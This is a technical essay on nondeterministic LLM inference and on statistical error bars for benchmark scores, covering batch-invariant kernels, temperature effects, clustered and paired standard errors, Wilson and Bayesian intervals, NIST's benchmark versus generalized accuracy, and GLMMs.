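Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab timed Qwen3-8B generating 1,000 short answers on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software.

Within weeks, the developers of the serving program SGLang built a deterministic mode on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. In the hardest test, 50 trials of a prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. At the time, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The developers recommended it mainly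 for debugging and reproducibility, so it suits evaluations that others should be able to repeat.

Another option is to calculate in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues say doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the number of near-ties at risk of flipping falls roughly in proportion to the size of the rounding error, so higher precision makes flips rarer but can't rule them out unless the results agree exactly.

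Cooper and his coauthors therefore wrote new kernels that fix the order of addition in a way that also works across different types of GPU. With ordinary BF16 software, 31% to 100% of problems produced text that differed between at least two of three GPU types. With the new kernels, the differences disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text differed for one problem, but the final answer was the same. The system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

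Another option is to keep the fast arithmetic and recalculate only the steps where the two leading tokens are close, as the MarginGate system of Chu and colleagues does. For two models, this made every tested sequence repeatable while recalculating 15% and 19% of the steps, and it added about half the delay of recalculating every step. For a reasoning model with more near-ties, it had to recalculate half of the steps.

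Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead fine-tuned a small model with a penalty for leaving too small a gap between the scores of the top two tokens. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut the number of flips by 35%, and the share of answers that differed between running alone and in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at gaps about as wide as before, so the training doesn't guarantee identical answers. It is also of little use for evaluating an existing model, because it changes the model.

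### Which set-ups meet the premise

An evaluator can meet the simulator premise by running a downloadable model on their own hardware in a deterministic serving mode. Without such a mode, they have to keep everything that affects the arithmetic the same. Verma's list for exact replay includes the model and software versions, GPU type and count, number format, attention backend, cache contents, and request order and batching. Recording all these settings doesn't guarantee identical output, but it makes a failed replay much easier to diagnose.

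Owning the hardware doesn't by itself make temperature-zero runs deterministic. Cooper and colleagues reran three models on the same GPUs with greedy decoding, changing only which requests shared a batch. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, between 6% and 25% of the paired answers differed. Another cause they found, unrelated to arithmetic, was that the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so an evaluation that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts.

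Most hosted services are not deterministic at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes Anthropic's documentation that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic", and notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that fixing the random seed usually doesn't help, because the seed controls the draw of tokens and not the arithmetic behind their probabilities. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some hosted reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outside evaluators can run it only through a hosted service.

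A single changed answer shows that a set-up is not deterministic, but matching answers are much weaker evidence that it is. If an answer had a 1% chance of changing on each rerun, ten reruns would all match the original about 90% of the time. Reruns on a lightly loaded machine may also perform the same sequence of arithmetic operations every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size didn't affect one model's calculations when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about half the steps, while a batch of 32 changed none. A useful test therefore varies the batch size, the order of the questions and the length of the prompts.

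Where the variation can't be removed, repeated runs measure its size. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies hosted models that judge other models' answers, and recommends running the judge at least five times. It also recommends reporting the share of items whose verdict ever changed separately from how often those verdicts changed. For a benchmark, this would distinguish instability in a few questions from slight instability in all of them. If the service reveals token probabilities, a single run might indicate how likely an answer is to change between runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

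Once runs differ, f(q) no longer has a single value. The evaluator can define it as the model's average score on question q over many runs, and the bank score as the average of those averages. A Gaussian process fitted to single runs then needs a nugget to allow for the noise. The noise matters more as the evaluator runs more of the bank. In the example with 1,000 questions, run-to-run variation of half a point is small compared with the standard error of 2.90 points after 200 questions. The two are equal after about 900 questions, and running the last 100 only once each still leaves at least half a point of uncertainty about the average score.

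## Error bars that treat the questions as a random sample

The usual error bar on a benchmark score shows the uncertainty in estimating the population score. In 2024 Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, set out several formulas for this error bar, and much of the later work on benchmark error bars extends or corrects them. The basic formula treats each question as an independent random draw from the unseen population. The next section examines this assumption.

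If the model's scores on n questions are s₁ to s_n, with average s̄, the standard error for the population score is

√( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n ).

For right-or-wrong scores, this formula gives almost exactly the √(p(1 − p)/n) of the 1,000-question example. The general formula matters for partial-credit scores, which vary less. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

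### Variance between questions and within them

Miller splits each score into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the model's average score on question i over many answers, and εᵢ is the amount by which one particular answer differs from that average. The variance of the estimated score is then

[Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)] / n.

Var(x) is the between-question variance, which arises because some questions are easier for the model than others. E(σᵢ²) is the within-question variance, the run-to-run variation on a single question averaged over all questions. If the evaluator collects K answers to each question and averages them, the within-question part shrinks to E(σᵢ²)/K and the between-question part stays the same. For a deterministic model, every εᵢ is zero and xᵢ is the score f(qᵢ), so all the variance lies between questions.

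Suppose that at temperature one, where the model samples each token from its calculated probabilities, the chance x of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the between-question variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The within-question variance is x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The two parts add up to 1/4.

Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third in this example, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability that the model gives to the right answer as the score. This removes the within-question variance without changing the average.

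### Lowering the temperature

Setting the temperature to zero also removes the within-question variance, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false test with one token per question, and its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The within-question variance is then 1/6 and the between-question variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so success probabilities above one half become 1 and those below one half become 0, in equal numbers. The within-question variance falls to 0, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4.

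For a bank of 1,000 such questions, the standard errors for the population score are:

| How the evaluator runs the model | Between-question variance | Within-question variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature one, one answer per question | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1.58 points |
| Temperature one, average of four answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1.12 points |
| Temperature one, probability of the right token | 1/12 | 0 | 0.91 points |
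| Temperature zero | 1/4 | 0 | 1.58 points |

So temperature zero is no more precise than a single answer per question at temperature one, and the evaluator can no longer improve the estimate by averaging repeated answers. A single right-or-wrong answer per question always has total variance p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so changing the temperature can change the total variance only by changing the average score.

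In Miller's other example, the average changes. The success probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so their average is 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so at temperature zero the expected score rises to 3/4. (The paper prints p = 1/4 here, but its own mean and the arithmetic both imply 3/4.) The between-question variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance of a single answer falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but the evaluator is now estimating a number 8.3 percentage points higher. *GYROval* mixes up the two examples, quoting the variances from one and the averages from the other as if they came from the same test.

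Miller makes an exception for an evaluator who wants to study the model at the new temperature, which would include a model that people will use at temperature zero. The argument also assumes that the target is the population score. If the target is the bank score, one answer to each of the 1,000 questions at temperature one gives a standard error of √((1/6)/1,000), or 1.29 points. At temperature zero, the standard error is zero. Temperature zero therefore helps an evaluator who wants a repeatable result on a published benchmark, but the result is then the share of questions that the model would get right more often than not at temperature one, instead of its average chance of success.

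Both examples use one-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning, picking the most probable token at each step need not lead to its most probable final answer, so the effect of temperature has to be measured. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the within-question and between-question variance for differences between pairs of models. On CRUXEval, a code-understanding benchmark, most of the variance was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures, much as in the true-or-false example.

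### Questions that come in groups

Miller's basic formula treats each question as a separate draw, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 1,000-question bank had ten questions on each of 100 passages, and the model always got all ten right or all ten wrong. The bank would then contain only 100 independent results. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error for the population score would be 4.58 points, instead of the 1.45 points given by the basic formula.

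Real benchmarks usually fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Miller's clustered standard error handles the whole range by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a group. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

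Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so DROP was about as informative as 1,040 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On the reading test RACE-H they were 0.51 and 0.46, so clustering made little difference.

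None of this depends on randomness in the model. A deterministic model that misreads a passage will misread it every time, and a new question bank would still contain different passages. But the clustered standard error again measures uncertainty in the population score, and grouping adds no uncertainty to the bank score after a complete deterministic run.

If the evaluator picks 200 of the bank's 1,000 questions individually and at random, the standard error of 2.90 points for the bank score holds even if the questions come in groups. It doesn't hold if they pick 20 whole passages instead. *GYROval* cites work by the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the general rule that whether to cluster standard errors depends on how the sample was collected, and that correlation within groups isn't enough reason by itself.

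Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on data with no run-to-run variation. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems, with one recorded outcome per task. Qiu estimated each system's score on all 500 tasks from 40 of them. The estimate had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when Qiu drew the 40 tasks at random and 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two projects.

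The ordinary 95% interval contained the full score 95% of the time when the 40 tasks were drawn at random and 83% of the time when they all came from one project. An interval from resampling whole projects, a common alternative to the clustered formula, did much worse. It contained the full score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because resampling a single project returns the same 40 tasks every time. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered methods, and SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects.

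Qiu uses results from other systems to estimate how alike the tasks within a project are. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same project and the evaluator uses V tasks per project, the ordinary interval should be √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) times as wide. With ρ estimated from ten earlier systems, coverage returned to 94% or 95%. For the two-project samples, three earlier systems worked nearly as well. Because ρ varied a lot between systems, the correction may not fit a system that is far from typical.

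Predicting how much the estimate would vary also required the finite-population correction for the number of projects. Without it, Qiu's predictions of the extra spread were 25% to 35% too high. Drawing five tasks from each of eight projects gave a slightly smaller spread than drawing 40 tasks at random, because the sample included eight of the ten projects that had five or more tasks.

A grouping widens the error bar only if the groups would change from one sample to the next. On MATH-500, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty as a group and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. Scores varied more between samples that included only some of the combinations, as the formula predicts. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage.

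### Two models on the same questions

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, and the models usually answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, both scores go up and the difference between them changes less. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the per-question differences in score. Compared with treating the two scores as independent, this lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n. The reduction comes entirely from the variance between questions, which is the only variance a deterministic model's score has.

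Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Rerunning the models would not change B's 2-point lead on these questions. How strongly that lead suggests B is better on the population of questions depends on how much their right answers overlap. If q_A is the share of the n questions that only A gets right and q_B the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is √([q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²]/n).

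If the two models' right answers are unrelated, as Wang assumes, A alone answers about 24 questions correctly, B alone answers about 26, and the standard error is 7.1 points. If B answers correctly every question that A does, plus two more, the standard error is 1.4 points. The paired comparison is then five times as precise, but those two questions are still the only evidence that B is better. If A and B had been equally likely to win each of them, B would have won both a quarter of the time.

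*Pinned and Still Unstable* found that in rankings made by AI judges at temperature zero, between a fifth and three quarters of the pairs of neighboring models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of this uncertainty came from the choice of a finite set of questions. The judges' run-to-run variation added at most one more indistinguishable pair.

Pairing works best together with averaging over repeated answers, but deterministic runs at temperature zero allow only pairing. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the within-question variance of a paired difference is usually larger than the between-question variance. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable when each model answers each problem once and the comparison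 is unpaired. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Scoring at temperature zero instead of using token probabilities also increases the number of questions needed. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the scores are token probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. At temperature zero, each score would be 0 or 1. If those scores average one half, the same formula with the same correlation requires about 2,180 questions.

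Leaderboards compare many models at once, which creates more chances for a false finding. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and repeats the advice not to lower the temperature to reduce variance. In simulations with four equally good models, testing each of the six pairs separately produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In real results from six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in paired tests, and three still did after a correction for the number of tests.

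### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation behind the 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which applies to averages of many independent scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation, including one with 15 competition mathematics problems and another with 20 tool-use tasks.

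They simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. Coverage falls quickly on smaller benchmarks, to about 77% for 10 questions and 50% for 3, according to an exact calculation for the same spread of accuracies.

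Much of the failure comes from perfect and zero scores. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated variance p(1 − p) is 0 and the interval has no width. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all numbers of right answers from 0 to n. Perfect and zero scores are therefore 2 of the n + 1 possible scores, which is half for 3 questions, 18% for 10 and 2% for 100. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, fail in the same way because every resample of a perfect score is also perfect.

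For a single model and independent questions, Bowyer and his coauthors recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that p and not from the observed score. The Bayesian interval is the 95% credible interval with a uniform prior on the accuracy. The three methods give these 95% intervals:

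| Right answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 79% to 100% |
| 14 of 15 | 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% | 70% to 98% |
| 140 of 200 | 64% to 76% | 63% to 76% | 63% to 76% |

With 200 questions, the choice of interval formula makes little difference, at least for accuracies well away from 0 and 100%. With 15 questions, the normal interval has zero width after a perfect score and extends above 100% after a single mistake. An interval of 100% to 100% is correct for the bank score of a deterministic model that answers all 15 correctly, but it is far too narrow for the population score, which the formula is meant to describe.

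The simulations also tested grouped questions and paired comparisons. On small benchmarks, Miller's clustered and paired intervals both had coverage well below the stated level. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy came close to the stated level at every benchmark size, and so did a Bayesian model of paired results.

These comparisons somewhat favor the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the same distributions that the methods used as priors. When the accuracies came from a narrower range, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide on small benchmarks, but less so as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals, so the recommendation seems sound for small benchmarks.

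### Finding groups from the wording

The clustered methods need someone to say which questions belong together. Reading tests come with passages, but many benchmarks have no such labels. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, proposed a hierarchical model that finds the groups from the wording of the prompts. The 2026 version, which Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, works as follows:

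1. A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The number of groups S is unknown. Its prior is broad and centers on about half the number of prompts.
3. For each possible S, a standard algorithm sorts the prompts into S groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. All prompts in a group share one success probability, which has a uniform prior.
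5. The overall score is the plain average of the groups' success probabilities, weighted by how well each S fits the results.

One study tested a statistical model that groups prompts, using four sets of attack prompts from the security tool Garak, two language models at a temperature of 0.75, and 25 runs of each prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping the prompts also reduced the error in predicting results on unseen prompts by 4% to 73%.

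On one set of attacks, the ordinary averages were 31% for one language model and 21% for the other. With groups found from embeddings, the averages were 26% and 24%. With hand-labeled groups they were 20% and 23%, so which model looked more vulnerable depended on the grouping.

The averages change because the method weights groups equally and so estimates a different quantity. Suppose a bank has 90 near-copies of one attack that succeeds 80% of the time and ten unrelated attacks that each succeed 20% of the time. The bank score is 74%, but the average over the 11 groups is 25%. The group average may be the better measure of how many kinds of attack work, but it equals the population score only if all groups are equally common in the population. Miller's clustered method keeps the ordinary average and changes only the error bar.

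For the language model with the 31% average, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40% and the grouped interval was 24% to 28%. The grouped interval is narrower, even though its method counts fewer independent prompts, because it covers only uncertainty about the success rates of the groups already in the bank. It leaves out the uncertainty from the possibility that a new benchmark would contain different groups, which Miller's clustered standard error measures.

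Using the 25 runs per prompt with a deterministic model would make the interval much too narrow, because the method would treat 25 identical answers as independent results. The calculation is possible with one run per prompt, but it treats any difference between two prompts in the same group as chance, even when the model would pass one and fail the other every time.

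## NIST's two accuracies: the fixed benchmark and the wider population

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report names two quantities that a benchmark error bar can describe. Benchmark accuracy (the bank score) is a model's performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy (the population score) is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

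According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear which of the two accuracies they are estimating. The average score over the bank is a reasonable estimate of both, but each estimate needs a different error bar.

### Two standard errors for one average

Suppose a model answers each of the bank's N questions K times, and let V be the between-question variance and W the within-question variance. The average score has variance (V + W/K) / N as an estimate of the population score, by Miller's split, and W / (NK) as an estimate of the bank score, by Zhou and colleagues' formula. V drops out of the second formula because every hypothetical repetition of the evaluation uses the same questions.

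Estimating W requires at least two answers per question. If the model gets question i right in a share rᵢ of its K answers, the average of K/(K − 1) × rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) over all questions is an unbiased estimate of W. The estimate of V is the variance of the rᵢ minus the estimate of W divided by K. With one answer per question, an evaluator can't tell how much of the spread in scores comes from randomness in the model's answers. The evaluator can still calculate the population score's error bar, because it then depends only on the total V + W.

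Take a made-up bank of 200 questions on which a model averages 70%, with V = 0.16 and W = 0.05:

| Answers per question | Standard error for the bank score | Standard error for the population score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.58 points | 3.24 points |
| 10 | 0.50 points | 2.87 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.83 points |

With one answer per question, the usual standard error is 3.24 points, which is right for the population score but about twice as large as it should be for the bank score. With ten answers per question, the usual standard error, calculated from the question averages, is 2.87 points, nearly six times as large as it should be for the bank score.

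### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the interval widths followed the same order as in the made-up bank. NIST found that the usual standard error gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method did, although the accuracy estimates were similar. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid but the widest of the three kinds compared. Repeating each question narrowed them, and a statistical model of question difficulty narrowed them further.

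In Zhou and colleagues' study of 99 programming problems, the correct interval for new problems was about four times as wide as the one for the problems tested. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so W was small compared with V.

NIST also reports that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a second model averages 73% on the made-up bank, and both models answer every question ten times. If W is 0.05 for both, the standard error of the 3-point difference on these 200 questions is 0.71 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points, so the second model is better on this bank.

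But the second model won't be better on every question. If the gap between the two models' chances of success has a standard deviation of 30 points from question to question, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 30/√200 = 2.12 points. The total standard error is then 2.24 points, and the interval for the population runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. Another 200 questions of the same kind might well favor the first model. Zhou and colleagues found this to be common. In their ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs were too close to separate for new problems.

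The relative sizes of V and W can differ even when accuracy doesn't. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that results for a single question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but that the table questions differed more from one another. Rerunning the models would therefore narrow the population interval less for the table questions than for the logic questions.

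### Modeling the difficulty of each question

The method that gave NIST's narrowest intervals is the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is well established in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, xᵢⱼ is the chance that model j answers question i correctly, and

log[ xᵢⱼ / (1 − xᵢⱼ) ] = aⱼ + dᵢ.

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. This link function lets the right side take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The model effect aⱼ measures the ability of model j. The question effect dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and the GLMM treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. "Mixed" means that the GLMM combines fixed effects (the aⱼ) with random effects (the dᵢ).

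Suppose aⱼ = 1 and τ = 2. The model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 27% for one that is one standard deviation harder and 95% for one that is one standard deviation easier. Generalized accuracy is the average of this chance over the whole distribution of difficulties, which is about 65%. This is lower than 73% because hard questions reduce the chance by more than easy ones raise it.

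A fitted GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Such estimates can help find faulty questions, which an average score would hide.

With both simulated and real data, Keller and colleagues found that a well-specified GLMM gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, but with less uncertainty. The reduction in uncertainty depends on the set-up and can be small. In the example with τ = 2, assuming normally distributed difficulties would narrow the interval by only about 3% if the evaluator had run one model often enough to know its chance of answering each question correctly.

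To use a GLMM, the evaluator has to assume that the normal distribution fits, that the question effects are independent, and that the log-odds scale is suitable. The simple version also assumes that a question is equally hard for every model, apart from differences in overall ability. If one model is good at chemistry and another at physics, this assumption is false, and the interval for the difference between them can be too narrow. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, avoids this problem by adding a random effect for each pair of task and model. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of a GLMM's assumptions against the data.

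Fitting a GLMM can also go wrong, as it did in a re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic. This benchmark turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates and makes 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The original study reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants than on the original problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and fitted a GLMM with a random difficulty for each template. Several of the fits didn't converge, so they resampled the templates 2,000 times and refitted the GLMM each time. With this method, the change in accuracy was significant for only eight models. The first fits had found two more significant changes, one of them from a degenerate fit.

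Larger versions add levels for subjects or whole benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute in which a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. This partial pooling helps when each benchmark has few results, but it requires a prior and careful checks that the fit has converged.

### The zero-width limit

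For a deterministic model that has answered the whole bank, each question's chance of success xᵢ is either 0 or 1. The within-question variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is therefore 0 for every question, so W = 0. The variance of the estimated bank score is

W / (NK) = 0,

whatever the number of runs. The between-question variance is the average of xᵢ² minus the square of the average of xᵢ. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of xᵢ² is the bank score B, so V = B − B² = B(1 − B). The variance for the population score is then

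(V + 0) / N = B(1 − B) / N.

If the model gets 140 of 200 questions right, the 95% interval is 70% to 70% for benchmark accuracy and 63.6% to 76.4% for generalized accuracy. Rerunning the model doesn't change either interval. If the evaluator runs only part of the bank, the approximation error and its finite-population correction apply again.

Similarly, repeated runs of a nondeterministic model reduce uncertainty about the fixed problems but can't eliminate uncertainty about the wider population. Ye simulated banks of 1,000 problems and estimated a quantity that is roughly the share of problems a model can solve at all. The median interval for the fixed problems was 14.9 points wide after 32 runs per problem, 6.0 points after 128 and 3.2 points after 512. The interval for the population would have been 5.7 points wide even if every problem's success probability were known exactly.

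Two runs that match on every question support a zero-width interval but don't quite establish it. If the runs are independent and would differ on an average of three or more of the 200 questions, the chance of seeing no differences is at most 5%. So if all 200 answers match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the expected number of differences is below three, which puts the standard error of the two-run average for the bank score below 0.43 points.

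A GLMM doesn't handle the deterministic limit well, because the log-odds formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When an evaluator fits one to a single model's repeated identical answers, the estimated spread of difficulties grows without limit unless a prior constrains it. With one answer per question, the fit can look normal, but part of the variation attributed to chance may be a fixed mismatch between the model and the question. A deterministic model would then seem to have within-question variation that wouldn't appear in reruns. Hardy and colleagues say they can't separate chance from fixed mismatch in their own data, because few of their agents attempted the same task twice under the same conditions.

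An evaluator can also run the whole bank deterministically and still have an uncertain result. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, point out that complete data leave no uncertainty about a description, such as how average earnings differ between two groups of US states, but the effect of a policy is still uncertain because nobody sees what would have happened in each state under the other policy. The effect of a prompt on the bank score is uncertain in the same way if an evaluator uses one prompt for a random half of the questions and another prompt for the rest. Running both prompts on every question removes that uncertainty.

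### Are benchmark questions a random sample?

The generalized-accuracy interval assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a population, which is sometimes true. Qiu built a pool of problems from 250 GSM-Symbolic templates with 20 variants each and had a language model answer every problem 64 times, so the score on the whole pool was known. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems and checked whether the ordinary 95% interval contained that score. It did 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template, but only 51% of the time when the problems came from just ten templates, although the interval was about as wide in both cases. As with Qiu's samples of programming tasks, the formula has to match how the evaluator drew the questions, and anyone with a known pool can check whether it does.

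Most benchmarks don't have such a pool. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the 100 most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode and dropped one with missing results. They describe the set as "a census of one window" rather than a random draw, and call it an idealization to treat the set as a sample from a wider population.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object to this kind of idealization in criminology. Researchers there often treat whatever records were easiest to get as a random sample from a population they never define. Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," and they call such a population circular because it is whatever population would make the data a random sample.

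Their objection matters in practice because the formula assumes independent draws. They simulated a probation officer who has a 50% chance of citing an offender after citing the previous one, and a 10% chance otherwise. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual standard error is 3.8 points, while the correct one is 5.8. Question writers may also be influenced by what they have just written. The usual error bar is too narrow if they write several questions around one idea, and may be too wide if they avoid topics they have already covered.

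Filtering causes a different problem. Suppose benchmark developers write 1,000 questions, and an existing model would answer 60% of them correctly. To make the test harder, they discard half of the questions that this model gets right. The model then scores 300 out of 700, or 43%, with a standard error of 1.9 points for the population. A confidence interval based on that standard error may be accurate for questions filtered the same way, but the score is about nine standard errors below the model's 60% on the original questions. A different model, with different weaknesses, would lose less. The standard error measures only how much the score would vary between similar samples, so it doesn't capture the effect of filtering.

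Computer-generated questions have a well-defined population, but it may not be the intended one. Długosz and colleagues found that the GSM-Symbolic variants contain systematically larger numbers than the original problems, although the benchmark's creators had denied this. For half of the models whose accuracy had changed significantly, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the larger numbers. A narrow interval for accuracy on the variants would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on problems like the originals.

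These problems favor interpreting the interval as describing the fixed bank. Abadie and colleagues recommend that researchers define the quantity they want to estimate before choosing a method, instead of letting their choice of standard error determine what they are estimating. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on using language models to screen research abstracts, treats a fully classified set of abstracts as a complete population and makes confidence intervals optional for it.

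The case for the population reading is that people rarely care about those particular questions. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies an old warning from language research to AI evaluation. Suppose one experimenter wants to show that people do better on nouns than on verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random. If both treat their own words as the only ones that matter, both can get statistically significant results, even though at least one of their general claims must be false. Two evaluators with different question banks could likewise reach opposite conclusions about deterministic models, each with a zero-width interval.

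Hardy and colleagues propose a narrower population, treating tasks as draws from each benchmark's own process of writing and grading. They add that generalizing to new tasks of this kind doesn't show that the benchmark represents all real-world uses. This population is less imaginary because the same writers could follow the same instructions again, but that doesn't make their choices independent. Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. Sterba (2009) found that some psychology methods textbooks reject formal inference from nonrandom samples, while others allow it under certain conditions.

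For a curated benchmark, the generalized-accuracy interval is best treated as a rough guide to how much the score might change if the same process produced another set of questions. The stated 95% assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which the benchmark alone can't verify. Comparing scores on random halves of the benchmark wouldn't test this assumption, because the split itself would introduce the randomness. Testing it would require a second set of questions from the same writers and a check of how often the intervals from the first set allow for the change in scores.

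## Random selection from a fixed question bank: Factorized Active Querying

An evaluator can pick questions at random from a finished benchmark, even though nobody can check that its writers drew them at random in the first place. Wu and colleagues built Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) on this idea. They treat each of the model's answers as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is the evaluator's choice of questions, as with random inputs for a simulator. FAQ estimates the model's score on the whole question bank, so the bank need not represent any wider population.

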